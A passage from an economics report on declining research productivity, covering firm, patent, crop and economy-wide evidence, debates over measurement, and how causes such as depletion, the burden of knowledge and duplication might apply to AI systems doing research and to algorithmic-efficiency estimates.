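| Four decades | 149 | 15% | −12.3% |

These figures measure progress by sales. In every group, fewer than 5% of firms had roughly constant research productivity, meaning it changed by less than 1% a year in either direction.

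This is the hardest evidence in the study to interpret. Sales can grow because of marketing, mergers or a rival's collapse. Companies also tend to join the stock market while they are growing quickly and to slow down as they mature, so part of the decline may reflect their age. The main sample also leaves out decades in which a firm's sales shrank, on the grounds that negative growth can't come from innovation. This exclusion matters less than one might expect. When the authors set all growth below 1% to 1%, the three-decade sample doubles to 986 firms and the decline is still 10.3% a year.

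### Germany and China

The United States has led the world in technology since the Second World War, so its experience may not apply to other countries. Boeing and Hünermund (2020) applied the company method to Germany and China in *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?*

The German data come from an official innovation survey for 1992 to 2017 that includes many small private firms. Depending on the sample, research effort per firm grew by 1.5% to 4.9% a year, while research productivity fell by 2.4% to 7.8% a year. At the average decline of 5.2%, research productivity halves about every 13 years, the same as in the American economy. The survey covers almost 65,000 firms, but participation is voluntary, and no measure could use more than 1,317 of them over two decades.

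For China, Boeing and Hünermund used data on listed companies between 2001 and 2019. Research effort per firm grew by more than 20% a year, and research productivity fell by an average of 24% a year, halving every three years. The low starting point is probably a better explanation for this steep fall than research becoming harder far faster in China than anywhere else. The share of listed firms doing any research rose from 40% in the first decade to 91% in the second, and a company that has just set up a laboratory will show a huge percentage rise in effort, much as Intel did after 1971. Boeing and Hünermund warn against extrapolating the 24% figure, and they found a fall of 7.3% a year when they compared only the early and late 2010s.

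### Depletion across fields

The table below lists the 2017 working paper's estimates of β, with duplication (λ) set at 1. The growth rate in the fourth column is the yearly fall in research productivity divided by β. The table leaves out medicines because their progress is measured in numbers of drugs or years, not as a percentage.

| Field | Change in research productivity per year | Half-life (years) | Growth of the technology per year | β |
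|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Computer chips | −6.8% | 10 | 35% | 0.2 |
| Listed firms, market value | −9.2% | 8 | 10% | 0.9 |
| Listed firms, sales | −11.1% | 6 | 10% | 1.1 |
| Listed firms, sales per worker | −4.5% | 15 | 4% | 1.1 |
| Listed firms, employment | −14.5% | 5 | 8% | 1.8 |
| American economy | −5.3% | 13 | 1.6% | 3.4 |
| Cotton, seeds | −3.4% | 21 | 1.4% | 2.5 |
| Cotton, seeds and protection | +1.3% | none (rising) | 1.4% | −0.9 |
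| Wheat, seeds | −6.1% | 11 | 0.9% | 6.8 |
| Wheat, seeds and protection | −3.3% | 21 | 0.9% | 3.7 |
| Soybeans, seeds | −7.3% | 9 | 1.2% | 6.3 |
| Soybeans, seeds and protection | −4.4% | 16 | 1.2% | 3.8 |
| Corn, seeds | −9.9% | 7 | 1.4% | 7.2 |
| Corn, seeds and protection | −6.2% | 11 | 1.4% | 4.5 |

Half-life and β can rank fields in opposite orders because the half-life measures the fall in research productivity per year, while β measures it per unit of progress. Research productivity in chips halved every 10 years, twice as fast as in wheat on the wider count. But the transistor count doubled about five times in those 10 years, while wheat yields would take nearly 80 years to double at their average growth rate. Each small gain in wheat yields made further research much harder, but the gains came so slowly that the yearly decline looks mild.

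At these values of β, doubling all the research ever done on chips would multiply the transistor count by about 32. Doubling all the research behind the American economy would raise TFP by about 23%, and doubling corn research, by the wider count, would raise yields by about 17%.

The ranking depends partly on the units of measurement, but for depletion in chips to match that of the economy, a doubling of the transistor count would have to count as an improvement of only about 4%. Measuring both by TFP doesn't close the gap. Using the alternative wage series, Bloom and colleagues put β for the economy at about 2.5, still far above the 0.3 for semiconductors.

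## Evidence from patents and company records that ideas are not harder to find

The case studies infer the supply of new ideas from growth in results such as crop yields or total factor productivity (TFP). If that growth is steady while research effort rises, research productivity falls by definition. But a discovery raises output only after a company has turned it into a product and customers have adopted it, so problems at either stage would look the same in these figures as a shortage of ideas. Several economists have therefore tried to measure the output of research more directly, and others have questioned whether percentage growth is the right measure.

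### Patents per dollar of research

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) separately examines how many patents companies obtain for their research and how much faster companies grow when they obtain more. It matches US patents to census records of nearly all private American employers outside farming from 1977 to 2021.

Research spending in these records roughly tripled, yet patents per dollar rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. Fort and colleagues adjust spending for consumer prices rather than wages. This overstates the growth of research effort, so patents per researcher probably rose even more.

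Because patents differ in quality, the authors also count citations by other firms and "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Both measures rose relative to research spending. Breakthroughs surged with personal computers and the internet, then fell back, but ended above their starting level.

Among companies listed on the stock market, patents per dollar were lower at the end of the period than at the start. Bloom and colleagues drew their company evidence from listed firms, but these firms' share of American patents fell from 63% to 55%, and manufacturers' share fell from over 70% to 30%. A study limited to either group therefore misses a growing part of American invention.

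The census records also show that when a company doubled its accumulated research spending in the late 1970s, it tended to obtain about 20% more patents. By the 2010s, the figure was about 39%. The elasticity, which is the percentage change in patents for each 1% change in research, rose from 0.26 to 0.48. These correlations may not be entirely causal, since a company with a promising project may raise its budget and file more patents at the same time. But that bias would have to grow over the decades to explain the rise in elasticity.

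The evidence is more mixed on whether patents became scarcer for everyone. If they did, companies with unchanged research should obtain fewer patents in each successive period. Fort and colleagues find a clear decline in only two of 18 combinations of patent measure, research measure and sample. However, one of the two is the most direct combination, patents granted against research spending. They accept that this result gives "some support" to the view that patents are getting harder to obtain, but it is hard to interpret, because a rise in the elasticity can by itself lower the estimate for companies with unchanged research.

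### What a patent stands for

Patents cover only some ideas, since companies keep others as trade secrets. Changes in the law or at the patent office can also alter the number of patents without any change in research. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented ideas could matter more for growth and could be the ones getting harder to find.

When depletion (β) is between 0 and 1, a researcher's absolute gains grow while the percentage gains shrink. Rising patents per researcher are therefore compatible with falling research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it, if each patent represents a fixed absolute improvement, but contradict it if each patent represents a fixed percentage improvement.

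Bloom and colleagues lean towards the second reading. They defend their definition of an idea partly on the grounds that it fits patent statistics for most of the 20th century. By that definition, the later rise in patenting should have brought faster growth. Since it didn't, either the average patent now represents a smaller percentage improvement or something other than ideas has held growth back.

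### The growth that patents do not explain

Fort and colleagues test whether patents have become less useful to the companies that own them. They compare the growth of each company's patent stock with the growth of its sales per worker over five years. Between 1977 and 1982, companies whose patent stock grew 10 percentage points faster had sales per worker that grew 1.2 points faster. Between 2012 and 2017, the difference was 3.7 points. The link grew stronger, when it should have weakened if patents had become less useful.

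A related calculation divides the total sales growth of patenting companies into the parts associated with patents, employment and everything else. The figures are rounded percentage points over each period.

| Period | Total sales growth | Patents | Employment | Other factors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1977–1982 | −5 | 1 | 9 | −15 |
| 1982–1987 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 1987–1992 | 27 | 2 | 6 | 19 |
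| 1992–1997 | 11 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1997–2002 | 15 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 2002–2007 | 10 | 3 | −1 | 8 |
| 2007–2012 | −6 | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| 2012–2017 | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |

Part of the jump between 1987 and 1992 occurred because the data began to cover finance in 1992. After 2007, patents were still associated with positive growth, while the other factors reduced it. Fort and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in conditions that affect all companies.

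The best reply to them is in the same table. Research spending tripled, but the growth associated with patents shows no upward trend. It was 4 percentage points in the mid-1980s and 2 in the 2010s. A dollar of research therefore still contributed less to percentage growth than before.

Fort and colleagues discuss this gap at length. Their estimates link research to the number of new patents, whereas growth depends on how fast the stock of patents expands. A company with 100 patents that adds 10 in a year expands its stock by 10%. Once it has 200, it must add 20 a year to keep up that rate. A company's patent stock also grows very fast when it gets its first patents, and it can't sustain that rate, so company records can't show patent growth rising indefinitely. Nationally, the growth rate of the patent stock did rise over the period, which supports their view.

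They suggest that ideas may now spread less between companies. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, the think tank where Goldschlag works, adds an ageing population and slower workforce growth, which reduce the number of start-ups, and lobbying by large companies. It argues that a large increase in new ideas from AI would face the same obstacles.

An essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, based on a 2025 draft of the study, blames markets that no longer shift business towards the most productive companies. It cites census research in which the average company's productivity kept growing at its earlier rate while less productive companies gained market share. The essay also reports that the stock market value of the average patent has fallen, and interprets this as a sign that markets reward good technology less. A decline in the quality of the average patent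 could also explain the fall.

If ideas spread less between companies, the economy gets less growth from the same research, even though each company's researchers are as productive as before. An economist could describe this as ideas becoming harder to find, or as ideas being no harder to find but spreading less.

### How obsolescence can hide research gains

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, compare research directly with productivity instead of using patents. Their census data cover American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, with more than 670,000 yearly observations of individual plants. In the earliest period, a company that did twice as much research as another in the same industry had plants that were about 0.7% more productive the following year. In 2008–2018, the gap was about 1.3%.

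The financial return on research also rose. Under the common assumption that research loses 15% of its value each year, an extra dollar of accumulated research spending was associated with about 9 cents more yearly revenue in the first period and about 24 cents more in the last.

Companies should keep adding research until its return only just covers its cost, so a large rise in returns needs an explanation. The main costs are interest on the money invested and the loss of value as the research becomes obsolete. Interest rates fell over the period and tax breaks made research cheaper, so neither explains the rise. Ando and colleagues also rule out several other causes, such as weaker competition for scientists, and conclude that research must be losing its value faster.

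They then estimate the rate of obsolescence from how much companies cut their own research when rivals do more. The estimate is 12% a year for the first period, 8% in the 1990s, 24% in the early 2000s and 32% in 2008–2018. These estimates are imprecise, with a standard error of 7.5 percentage points for the last one, but the increase is large.

Suppose an industry has 100 units of useful knowledge. Its researchers add 10 units a year and 5 become obsolete, so the stock grows by 5%. Now suppose that twice as many researchers add 20 units to a stock of the same size, but 15 become obsolete, so the stock still grows by 5%. Research productivity, measured as growth divided by research effort, is half what it was, even though each researcher adds as much knowledge as before.

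This describes individual companies better than the whole economy. VisiCalc, an early spreadsheet program, lost its market to Lotus in 1983. The research behind VisiCalc lost its commercial value, but customers got a better program, and the economy did not become less productive. Ando and colleagues argue that faster replacement can still slow growth for a time, because more research goes into replacing existing products instead of creating new kinds, and each innovation is used for a shorter time.

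Their productivity results have a similar limitation, because they compare companies within an industry and remove the changes that all companies share in a given year. The results therefore show that research gives a company a bigger lead over its competitors than it used to, but not that the industry as a whole improves faster. The productivity measure is also based on revenue, so a company that can charge higher prices looks more productive.

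Ando and colleagues say that the return after obsolescence may not have risen. At the 15% rate, returns rose about 15 percentage points, while estimated obsolescence rose about 19. They also argue that managers would surely have noticed a fall in research productivity of 8–10% a year and cut their budgets. But chip makers raised their budgets despite a similar fall, because demand for chips was growing fast.

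### Research that keeps yields from falling

Pest-resistant crops can become obsolete as pests evolve to attack them, and yields then fall unless breeders replace the crops. In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, the agricultural economists Alston and Pardey (2022) argue that Bloom and colleagues leave this out and also get the timing wrong. Bloom and colleagues look only five years ahead in their crop studies, whereas Alston and Pardey favour models in which the effect of research takes many years to peak and then fades, lasting 35 to 50 years in total.

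In these models, productivity depends on a stock of knowledge that research builds up and obsolescence wears down. If research effort stays constant, the stock eventually stops growing, because all the new research goes into replacing what is lost. Productivity then stops growing too, even though researchers are as good at their jobs as ever. When research effort grows steadily, the stock grows at the same rate, which gives

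growth of productivity = e × growth of research effort

where e is the percentage rise in productivity from a 1% larger stock of knowledge. If e is 0.3, research effort must grow by 5% a year for productivity to grow by 1.5%.

This has the same form as the result for steady growth in Jones's model, with e in place of λ/β, so a long period of steady growth can't show which model is right. The models differ most when research effort stops growing. Progress then slows but never stops in Jones's model, whereas it does stop in the models Alston and Pardey prefer. If Alston and Pardey are right, a constant number of researchers would achieve even less than the original study implies.

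Alston and Pardey also count new wheat varieties, a more direct measure of what breeders produce. American farmers planted 33 varieties in 1919 and 186 in 2019. About 20 to 30 new varieties came into use each year between 1985 and 2004, rising to about 70 a year by the mid-2010s. The number of wheat-breeding scientists had stayed at around 200 since the 1970s. Relative to the stock of past research, the number of new varieties each year fell until the early 1990s, levelled off, and rose after 2000.

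That flat number of scientists is hard to reconcile with Bloom and colleagues' estimate that research effort on wheat seeds rose sixfold between 1969 and 2009. The dispute is therefore partly about how much research took place.

Counting new crop varieties has the same weakness as counting patents. Wheat yields rose by a roughly constant amount each year while the number of new varieties surged, so the average new variety added less to the national yield. Alston and Pardey reply that many varieties suit particular local conditions or replace ones that no longer resist pests. Farmers do replace varieties sooner than they used to, with the average age of those in their fields falling from 16 years in 1960 to 9.3 in 2019. Slow yield growth is therefore poor evidence that new varieties are harder to create, but it is still evidence that raising yields by a given percentage takes more of them.

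The two economists also cite a review of 492 studies that found the financial returns to farm research are as high as ever. Returns can stay high even as percentage gains shrink, because a 1% improvement is worth more when the harvest is larger.

### Percentages or absolute amounts

Alston and Pardey say they would object much less to the original paper if it had been titled "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" and had kept to that question. Its authors concede that this title would in some ways be more accurate.

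The economist Brad DeLong, who also wrote Equitable Growth's later comment on the paper, goes further in *Must-Read* (2017), a response to an early draft. He notes that 25 doublings since the early 1970s had made chips about 32 million times as dense, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first did. The draft put the increase in researchers at 25-fold, which DeLong finds unsurprising given how much larger the step is.

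How much this matters depends on the technology. The table applies both measures to Bloom and colleagues' estimates. The absolute figures are approximate and use each technology's average growth rate.

| Technology | Yearly percentage gain per researcher | Yearly absolute gain per researcher |
|---|---:|---:|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | fell 18-fold | rose about 170,000-fold |
| Corn, seed research, 1969–2009 | fell 52-fold | fell about 30-fold |
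| American economy, 1930s–2000s | fell 41-fold | fell about 13-fold |

Measuring progress in chips by the number of transistors added, rather than by percentage growth, turns the decline in research productivity into a rise. But an absolute count is also a flawed measure, because a thousand extra transistors would have transformed a chip in 1971 and would make no noticeable difference to one with billions. Corn yields and national productivity have risen only a few-fold at most, so measuring their absolute gains makes the decline in research productivity smaller but does not eliminate it.

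There is evidence that absolute amounts describe the progress of whole economies better than percentages do. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) found that TFP rises along a straight line rather than an exponential curve. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) tests this more formally. (This is Callum Jones, not Charles Jones of the growth models.) If American TFP in 1947 is set at 1, it has risen by about 0.025 a year since. That was 2.5% growth at first, but 1.25% once TFP had doubled 40 years later.

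A straight line fitted to TFP from 1947 to 1983 predicted the years 1984–2019 closely, while an exponential curve fitted to the same period ended up well above actual TFP. A longer test, with data from 1890 to 2022, started with a 90% probability that the exponential model was better and updated that probability according to how well each model forecast TFP ten years ahead. By the end, the additive (straight-line) model had a probability close to 100%. It also did better in most of 23 countries, where the exponential model's forecast errors were typically 30% to 60% larger.

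The yearly amount rose sharply in the United States around 1930, and Philippon finds earlier jumps in the late 1600s and early 1800s. If such jumps continue, growth over several centuries could look more like an exponential curve than a straight line. Callum Jones and colleagues also say they can't rule out an upward curve gentler than an exponential.

Additive growth explains why percentage growth has slowed, but research productivity still falls. If TFP rises by the same amount each year while the number of researchers grows, each researcher adds less, even in absolute terms. In the idea production function, with duplication (λ) set at 1, this pattern requires β to be above 1. Callum Jones and colleagues instead infer a β close to 1, which would fit constant yearly gains only if useful research effort had hardly grown. They distrust the research figures, which cover only a fraction of innovative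 activity and are mostly missing before the Second World War.

### What both sides accept

None of this work overturns the basic finding that steady percentage gains have taken a growing amount of research. The dispute is over why. Using their own figures, Alston and Pardey find that American productivity growth per unit of research fell 38-fold between 1935 and 2005, close to Bloom and colleagues' 41-fold. Fort and colleagues find the same pattern in census data, where research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. Ando and colleagues accept that productivity growth has fallen relative to research spending. In a review for the OECD, Clancy finds "considerable consensus about what the data show".

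## Why steady progress takes more researchers, and which causes would apply to AI

One possible cause of falling research productivity is that the easiest improvements come first, leaving harder ones for anyone who continues the work. Other possible causes are limits of human researchers, who need years of training, repeat each other's work, differ in ability and crowd into popular topics. AI systems would face the same harder problems, but might not share all of these human limits.

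Growth figures alone can't separate the causes. Economists use the overall fall in research productivity to estimate depletion (β), which measures how much harder the next percentage gain becomes. Their estimates therefore include any human limit that tightens as technology advances. In their published study, Bloom and colleagues estimate β at about 3.1 for the American economy. If a third of that came from limits on what people can learn, an AI workforce without those limits would face a β of about 2.1. Doubling the total research ever done would then raise the level of technology by about 40% instead of 25%.

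### The easiest gains come first

Depletion is the cause that applies most directly to AI. Once researchers have made the easy improvements to a chip or a crop, an AI system that takes over has to start where they stopped. If it is fast and cheap to run, its developer can do more research, but the remaining improvements are no easier.

The main evidence for depletion is that research productivity has fallen in nearly every field with good records. Other causes, such as cautious drug regulators and crop pests that adapt, may explain part of the fall.

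AI could offset some depletion by searching where people have not. *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco by the economist Benjamin Jones (2026; not the Charles Jones of the growth models), compares research to walking down an endless corridor and choosing which doors to open. People mostly choose directions near their own field, where they can judge what looks promising. GNoME, a system from Google DeepMind, learned from known stable materials and proposed about ten times as many new ones that it predicts to be stable. Someone still has to find out which of these are useful, and Jones points out that choosing a direction is often only the beginning of a research project.

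A larger supply of ideas would not end depletion. If AI made every researcher ten times as productive but left β unchanged, a workforce of constant size would eventually reach a level of technology 10^(1/β) times as high as it would have otherwise. That is 100,000 times as high for chips, with β at 0.2, but only about twice as high for the American economy, with β at 3.1. In both cases, percentage growth would jump and then fall back towards its earlier path.

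### The burden of knowledge

New researchers have to learn what is already known in their field before they can add to it, and the amount to learn keeps growing. Benjamin Jones argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) that people respond by studying longer or specialising. Longer study shortens their working lives, and specialists need colleagues to cover what they don't know. Each person therefore contributes less, even if the remaining ideas are no harder to find.

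Jones finds the trends that this explanation predicts in data on many inventors. Over time, inventors have become older at their first patent, more specialised, and more likely to work in teams. Inventors in fields with more accumulated knowledge are also more specialised and rely more on teamwork. Surprisingly, age at first invention hardly differs between fields. This suggests that inventors in knowledge-heavy fields cope by narrowing their expertise, not by studying for longer than others.

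Benjamin Jones (2010), in *Age and Great Invention*, finds that innovators who start later do not make up for it by being more productive after early middle age, so they produce less over their careers. If a scientist's best years run from 25 to 45, one who starts at 30 loses a quarter of them.

Specialists also find it hard to change direction. In his 2026 talk, Jones shows that the further researchers move from their previous work, the less likely their next paper is to have a large impact. This penalty grew between the 1970s and the 1990s, and again by the 2010s. Patents show the same pattern.

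Each of these trends could have another explanation. For example, expensive equipment may have encouraged larger teams, and the job market may have kept people in education longer. The burden of knowledge is persuasive mainly because it explains all the trends together.

AI systems may largely avoid the growing amount of study that human researchers need. A language model takes in much of the published literature during training, and every copy has the same knowledge. If 10,000 people each need an extra year of study, they lose 10,000 years of research time in total, whereas a developer trains a model once, however many copies it runs. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, add that AI systems doing research could be experts in many fields at once and apply insights from one to another. These systems would still lack knowledge that nobody writes down,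 such as how to get a difficult experiment to work.

The burden of knowledge grows as knowledge accumulates, so it is probably part of the β that economists measure in human research. This is a strong reason to expect a lower β for AI.

### Duplication between parallel teams

When two laboratories make the same discovery, one of them adds nothing. The duplication parameter (λ) accounts for this and other losses from working in parallel. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume a λ of 0.75, which they call conservative, and cite evidence that it is above 0.5. The table shows how much the value of λ matters, before accounting for any depletion.

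| λ | Pace of progress with 100 times the researchers | Researchers needed for ten times the pace |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 32 times | 22 times |
| 0.875 | 56 times | 14 times |
| 1 | 100 times | 10 times |

A company that runs a million copies of a model could avoid some duplication by giving the copies different problems and letting them all read each other's results immediately, including the failures. Rival companies would still keep their results secret, so they would repeat each other's work.

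A very large workforce might also run out of tasks it can do in parallel. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a version of the model in which growth rises with the logarithm of research effort, because researchers do the most easily divided tasks first. Without allowing for depletion, multiplying research effort by 10 million then raises technology growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, about 13-fold, compared with about 180,000-fold if λ is fixed at 0.75.

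Doubling research effort raises growth by similar amounts in the two versions, 52% in one and 68% in the other. Estimates of λ from human research are therefore a poor guide to what millions of AI researchers would achieve.

### Less able recruits

When a field expands quickly, employers may have to hire people they would once have turned away. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, while researchers' share of the labour force tripled. They infer ability from earnings, using a model in which people decide whether to go to college and whether to become researchers.

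Their data show that people who leave research earn less than those who stay. If the people who leave are typical of researchers who almost chose another career, then such researchers are less able than average, and expanding the profession would bring in more people like them.

Most of the estimated decline comes from the growth of college education. But researchers became a smaller share of college graduates over the period, which slightly raised researchers' average ability.

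A 49% fall over 57 years is about 1.2% a year. Bloom and colleagues made a similar allowance for less able graduates by adding one percentage point to annual wage growth, which reduced the fall in research productivity for chips from 18-fold to about 12-fold. Declining talent could therefore explain a noticeable part of the fall in research productivity, but not most of it.

The decline in researchers' average ability has a larger effect on long-run forecasts. Average ability stops falling once research stops taking a growing share of the workforce, so Ekerdt and Wu treat this loss as temporary. When they separate it from permanent depletion, the long-run growth rate predicted by standard models becomes 1.85 times as high. In Charles Jones's 1995 model, that adds half a percentage point to annual growth.

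In an appendix to a later version of the paper, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) look for signs of declining ability outside the earnings data. They compare two groups of young Americans, one followed by government surveys from 1979 and the other from 1997. Those who became scientists and engineers had lower aptitude scores in the later group, but other workers' scores showed no such decline.

Similarly, inventors who obtained their first patent in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who obtained theirs in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu caution that differences in experience, including those due to the burden of knowledge, could explain part of this gap.

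Copies of one model do not differ in ability, so a developer can add more of them without lowering the average. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Ekerdt and Wu for the claim that about half of the apparent loss from adding researchers in parallel comes from a decline in average talent. They conclude that λ would be closer to 1 for AI. Closing half the gap between 0.75 and 1 would give a λ of 0.875.

That adjustment may be too large. Dividing research spending by wages already corrects for some differences in ability, so raising λ as well could count the same correction twice. Ekerdt and Wu lower β instead of raising λ. If researchers were less able than economists had assumed, the same progress took less effective research. Ideas were then not getting harder to find as quickly as it seemed, which would help both human and AI researchers.

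### Crowding onto the same ideas

Even able and well-trained researchers can concentrate on too few ideas. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, looked for this in 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They took the ten most distinctive keywords in each abstract and calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 if a few dominate. The coefficient was flat until 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 by 2025. AI's share of the papers grew from 40% to over 55% in the same years.

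Researchers also moved into AI from other areas. The study assigned authors to AI, systems or theory according to what they mostly published each year. Of about 919,000 changes of field, 54% were moves into AI. Some of this reflects AI's size, but at most 46% of the changes were moves out of AI, so it gained more researchers from the other two fields than it lost to them.

To test whether ideas run out, Lu and colleagues treat a noun as an idea once it appears in at least ten papers in two consecutive years. They count it as dead after three years below that standard. New ideas surged after AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, and again after the Transformer. Each time, the number of ideas in use rose towards a new ceiling and then fell, more steeply after the Transformer. The number seems to be starting to fall again in the era of large language models, although Lu and colleagues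 say this finding needs more years of data. They find a similar cycle in structural biology.

In standard growth models, the research community matters only through its size. Lu and colleagues argue that what researchers choose to work on matters too, because a successful approach draws people away from the alternatives that the next breakthrough would have built on. They distinguish this effect from ordinary depletion.

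It is well documented that attention has narrowed, but not that this has done harm. The study counts words, and researchers may drop a word because they have found a better one. AI systems also improved rapidly in the same years, and the study acknowledges that concentrating on the best available approach can be efficient. Its claim that this concentration will hold back later breakthroughs is still a prediction.

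Research that uses AI as a tool is also narrower than other research. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, a 2026 study in *Nature* by Hao, Xu and colleagues, examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who did not.

A language model then placed each paper on a map, with similar papers close together. Judging by how far batches of papers spread across the map, the typical batch of AI papers covered a range of topics 4.63% smaller than a batch of other papers. The most likely reason is that scientists use AI most where there is plenty of data to analyse.

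The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers. Because only 0.75% of the papers used AI, it doesn't measure how much science as a whole has narrowed. It is also small compared with a threefold difference in output.

Papers that build on the same AI paper cite each other 22% less than papers that build on the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues call these groups of papers "lonely crowds" and suggest that the work in them overlaps more. The study can't fully establish that AI caused any of these differences, and it mostly covers older tools for analysing data, not systems that choose their own research topics.

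Many copies of one model could duplicate each other's work more than people do, because identical training may lead them to choose the same ideas. Even different models can make similar errors. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, a review by Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), cites chemistry and physics tests in which the errors of leading models from four companies had correlations above 0.8. At a correlation of 0.8, averaging any number of answers is no more reliable than averaging 1.25 independent ones.

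The review also warns of a feedback loop in which papers written with AI become training data for later models, which then repeat the same patterns.

Research involves more than averaging answers, though, and developers can spread AI researchers out by telling copies to pursue different approaches or by training several models on different data. Human researchers crowd into popular topics partly because those topics help their careers, an incentive that would not apply to copies of a model. Crowding among AI researchers would therefore depend heavily on how developers assign the work.

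### Human and AI researchers compared

None of these studies divides the total fall in research productivity among the five causes, so the table shows the direction of each effect but not its size. The table also assumes that AI systems can do a researcher's whole job and leaves out shortages of computing power and experiments.

| Cause | Evidence from research so far | Expected effect of AI researchers |
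|---|---|---|
| Depletion | Research productivity fell in nearly every field studied, though other causes contributed | Remains, but AI may find ideas in areas that people have not searched |
| Burden of knowledge | Inventors start later, specialise more and rely more on teams; changing field has become more costly | Much weaker, except for knowledge that nobody has written down |
| Duplication | Uncertain; λ of 0.75 is a common assumption | Weaker within one company, but still present between rivals and possibly severe in very large workforces |
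| Falling average talent | Estimated 49% decline in the ability of American researchers, 1960–2017 | Absent among copies of one model |
| Crowding | Attention in computer science narrowed after 2017; papers that use AI cover a 4.63% smaller range of topics | Could get worse with many copies of one model, unless developers vary the models and their tasks |

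## Research effort and progress within AI

People improve AI through research, so the accounting that economists use for chips and crops also works for AI, but the inputs are different. AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes so much computing power that the leading developers spend more on it than on researchers. A measure of research effort in AI therefore has to account for experiment compute, the computing power used to try out ideas, as well as staff.

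### How fast the inputs have grown

Staff numbers at the leading AI developers grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, according to a review of available data in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Ho and Whitfill (2025) report in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year between late 2022 and 2025.

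At that pace, a company's staff grows 18-fold in about three and a half years, while research effort on chips took 43 years to grow as much. Worldwide research effort in all fields grows by less than 5% a year, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

These figures count all employees, and the number of researchers may have grown at a different rate. They also cover a few companies that were small when the data begin, and the figures for Intel have the same weakness.

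Experiment compute is harder to track because no developer has published how its own grew over time. Cunningham and colleagues report that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute for the final training of models it released. The other 90% went to experiments, broadly defined as any training that did not directly shape a public product. They cite similar proportions for Chinese developers and for OLMo 3, a family of open models. As a stand-in for the growth of experiment compute, they use the total capacity of the world's AI chips, which rises about 3.3-fold a year. Ho and Whitfill use OpenAI's yearly spending on compute, which rose about 3.7-fold a year.

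Figures for total research spending are even scarcer. Ho and Whitfill put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, which makes compute 59% of the total. Compute's share rises to about 75% when they count only research staff, add pay in shares and include a broader set of research costs. Epoch AI reported in February 2026 that compute was the dominant expense at all three AI companies for which it could make estimates, although its compute figures include the cost of serving customers.

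AI systems that help with the research also use computing power. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what any developer spends on this.

Another problem with dividing research spending by a wage, as Bloom and colleagues do, is that it ignores the falling price of computing. Computing power per dollar has improved about 1.5-fold a year for decades, according to the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). If a developer spends $1 billion on compute in each of two years and wages stay the same, its measured research effort does not change, but it can run about 50% more experiments in the second year. Any progress from those extra experiments then looks like higher research productivity, whereas it would look like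 the result of more input if computing power were counted directly. Cunningham and colleagues prefer to count the inputs themselves, and point out that no existing price index suits AI research.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

The usual measure of research output in AI is algorithmic efficiency. If developers can match last year's model with a third of the computation, efficiency has tripled. The measure includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms, and most estimates concern training a model, not running it.

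Researchers infer algorithmic efficiency from the improvement in models that larger training runs do not explain, much as economists infer total factor productivity from the growth that labour and capital do not explain. For each model, the researchers need the computing power used to train it, a score for its capabilities, and its release date.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) describes two ways of using these data. One is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it, and plot how the computation they needed fell over time. There are rarely enough models for this to work well. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from these two models alone would imply a gain of more than 200 million-fold in a year.

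The alternative is to fit a statistical model that relates performance to computing power and time. This uses all the data at once, but the estimate depends on the assumed relationship. In a 2024 study, Anson Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers had equally good methods on any given date, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that the resulting bias could be large in either direction, and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

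The table gives the main estimates that Epoch AI collected. They come from the 2024 study, a second one by Ho and colleagues in 2025, and other 2025 studies by Aaron Scher and by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. Pre-training is the first and usually longest phase of training, in which a language model learns from a large body of text. Ranges are 95% intervals unless marked otherwise.

| Estimate | Covers | Yearly gain | Range |
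|---|---|---:|---:|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | Mostly pre-training | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, simpler regression | Mostly pre-training | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| Scher, 2025, overall judgement | Mostly pre-training | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80%) |
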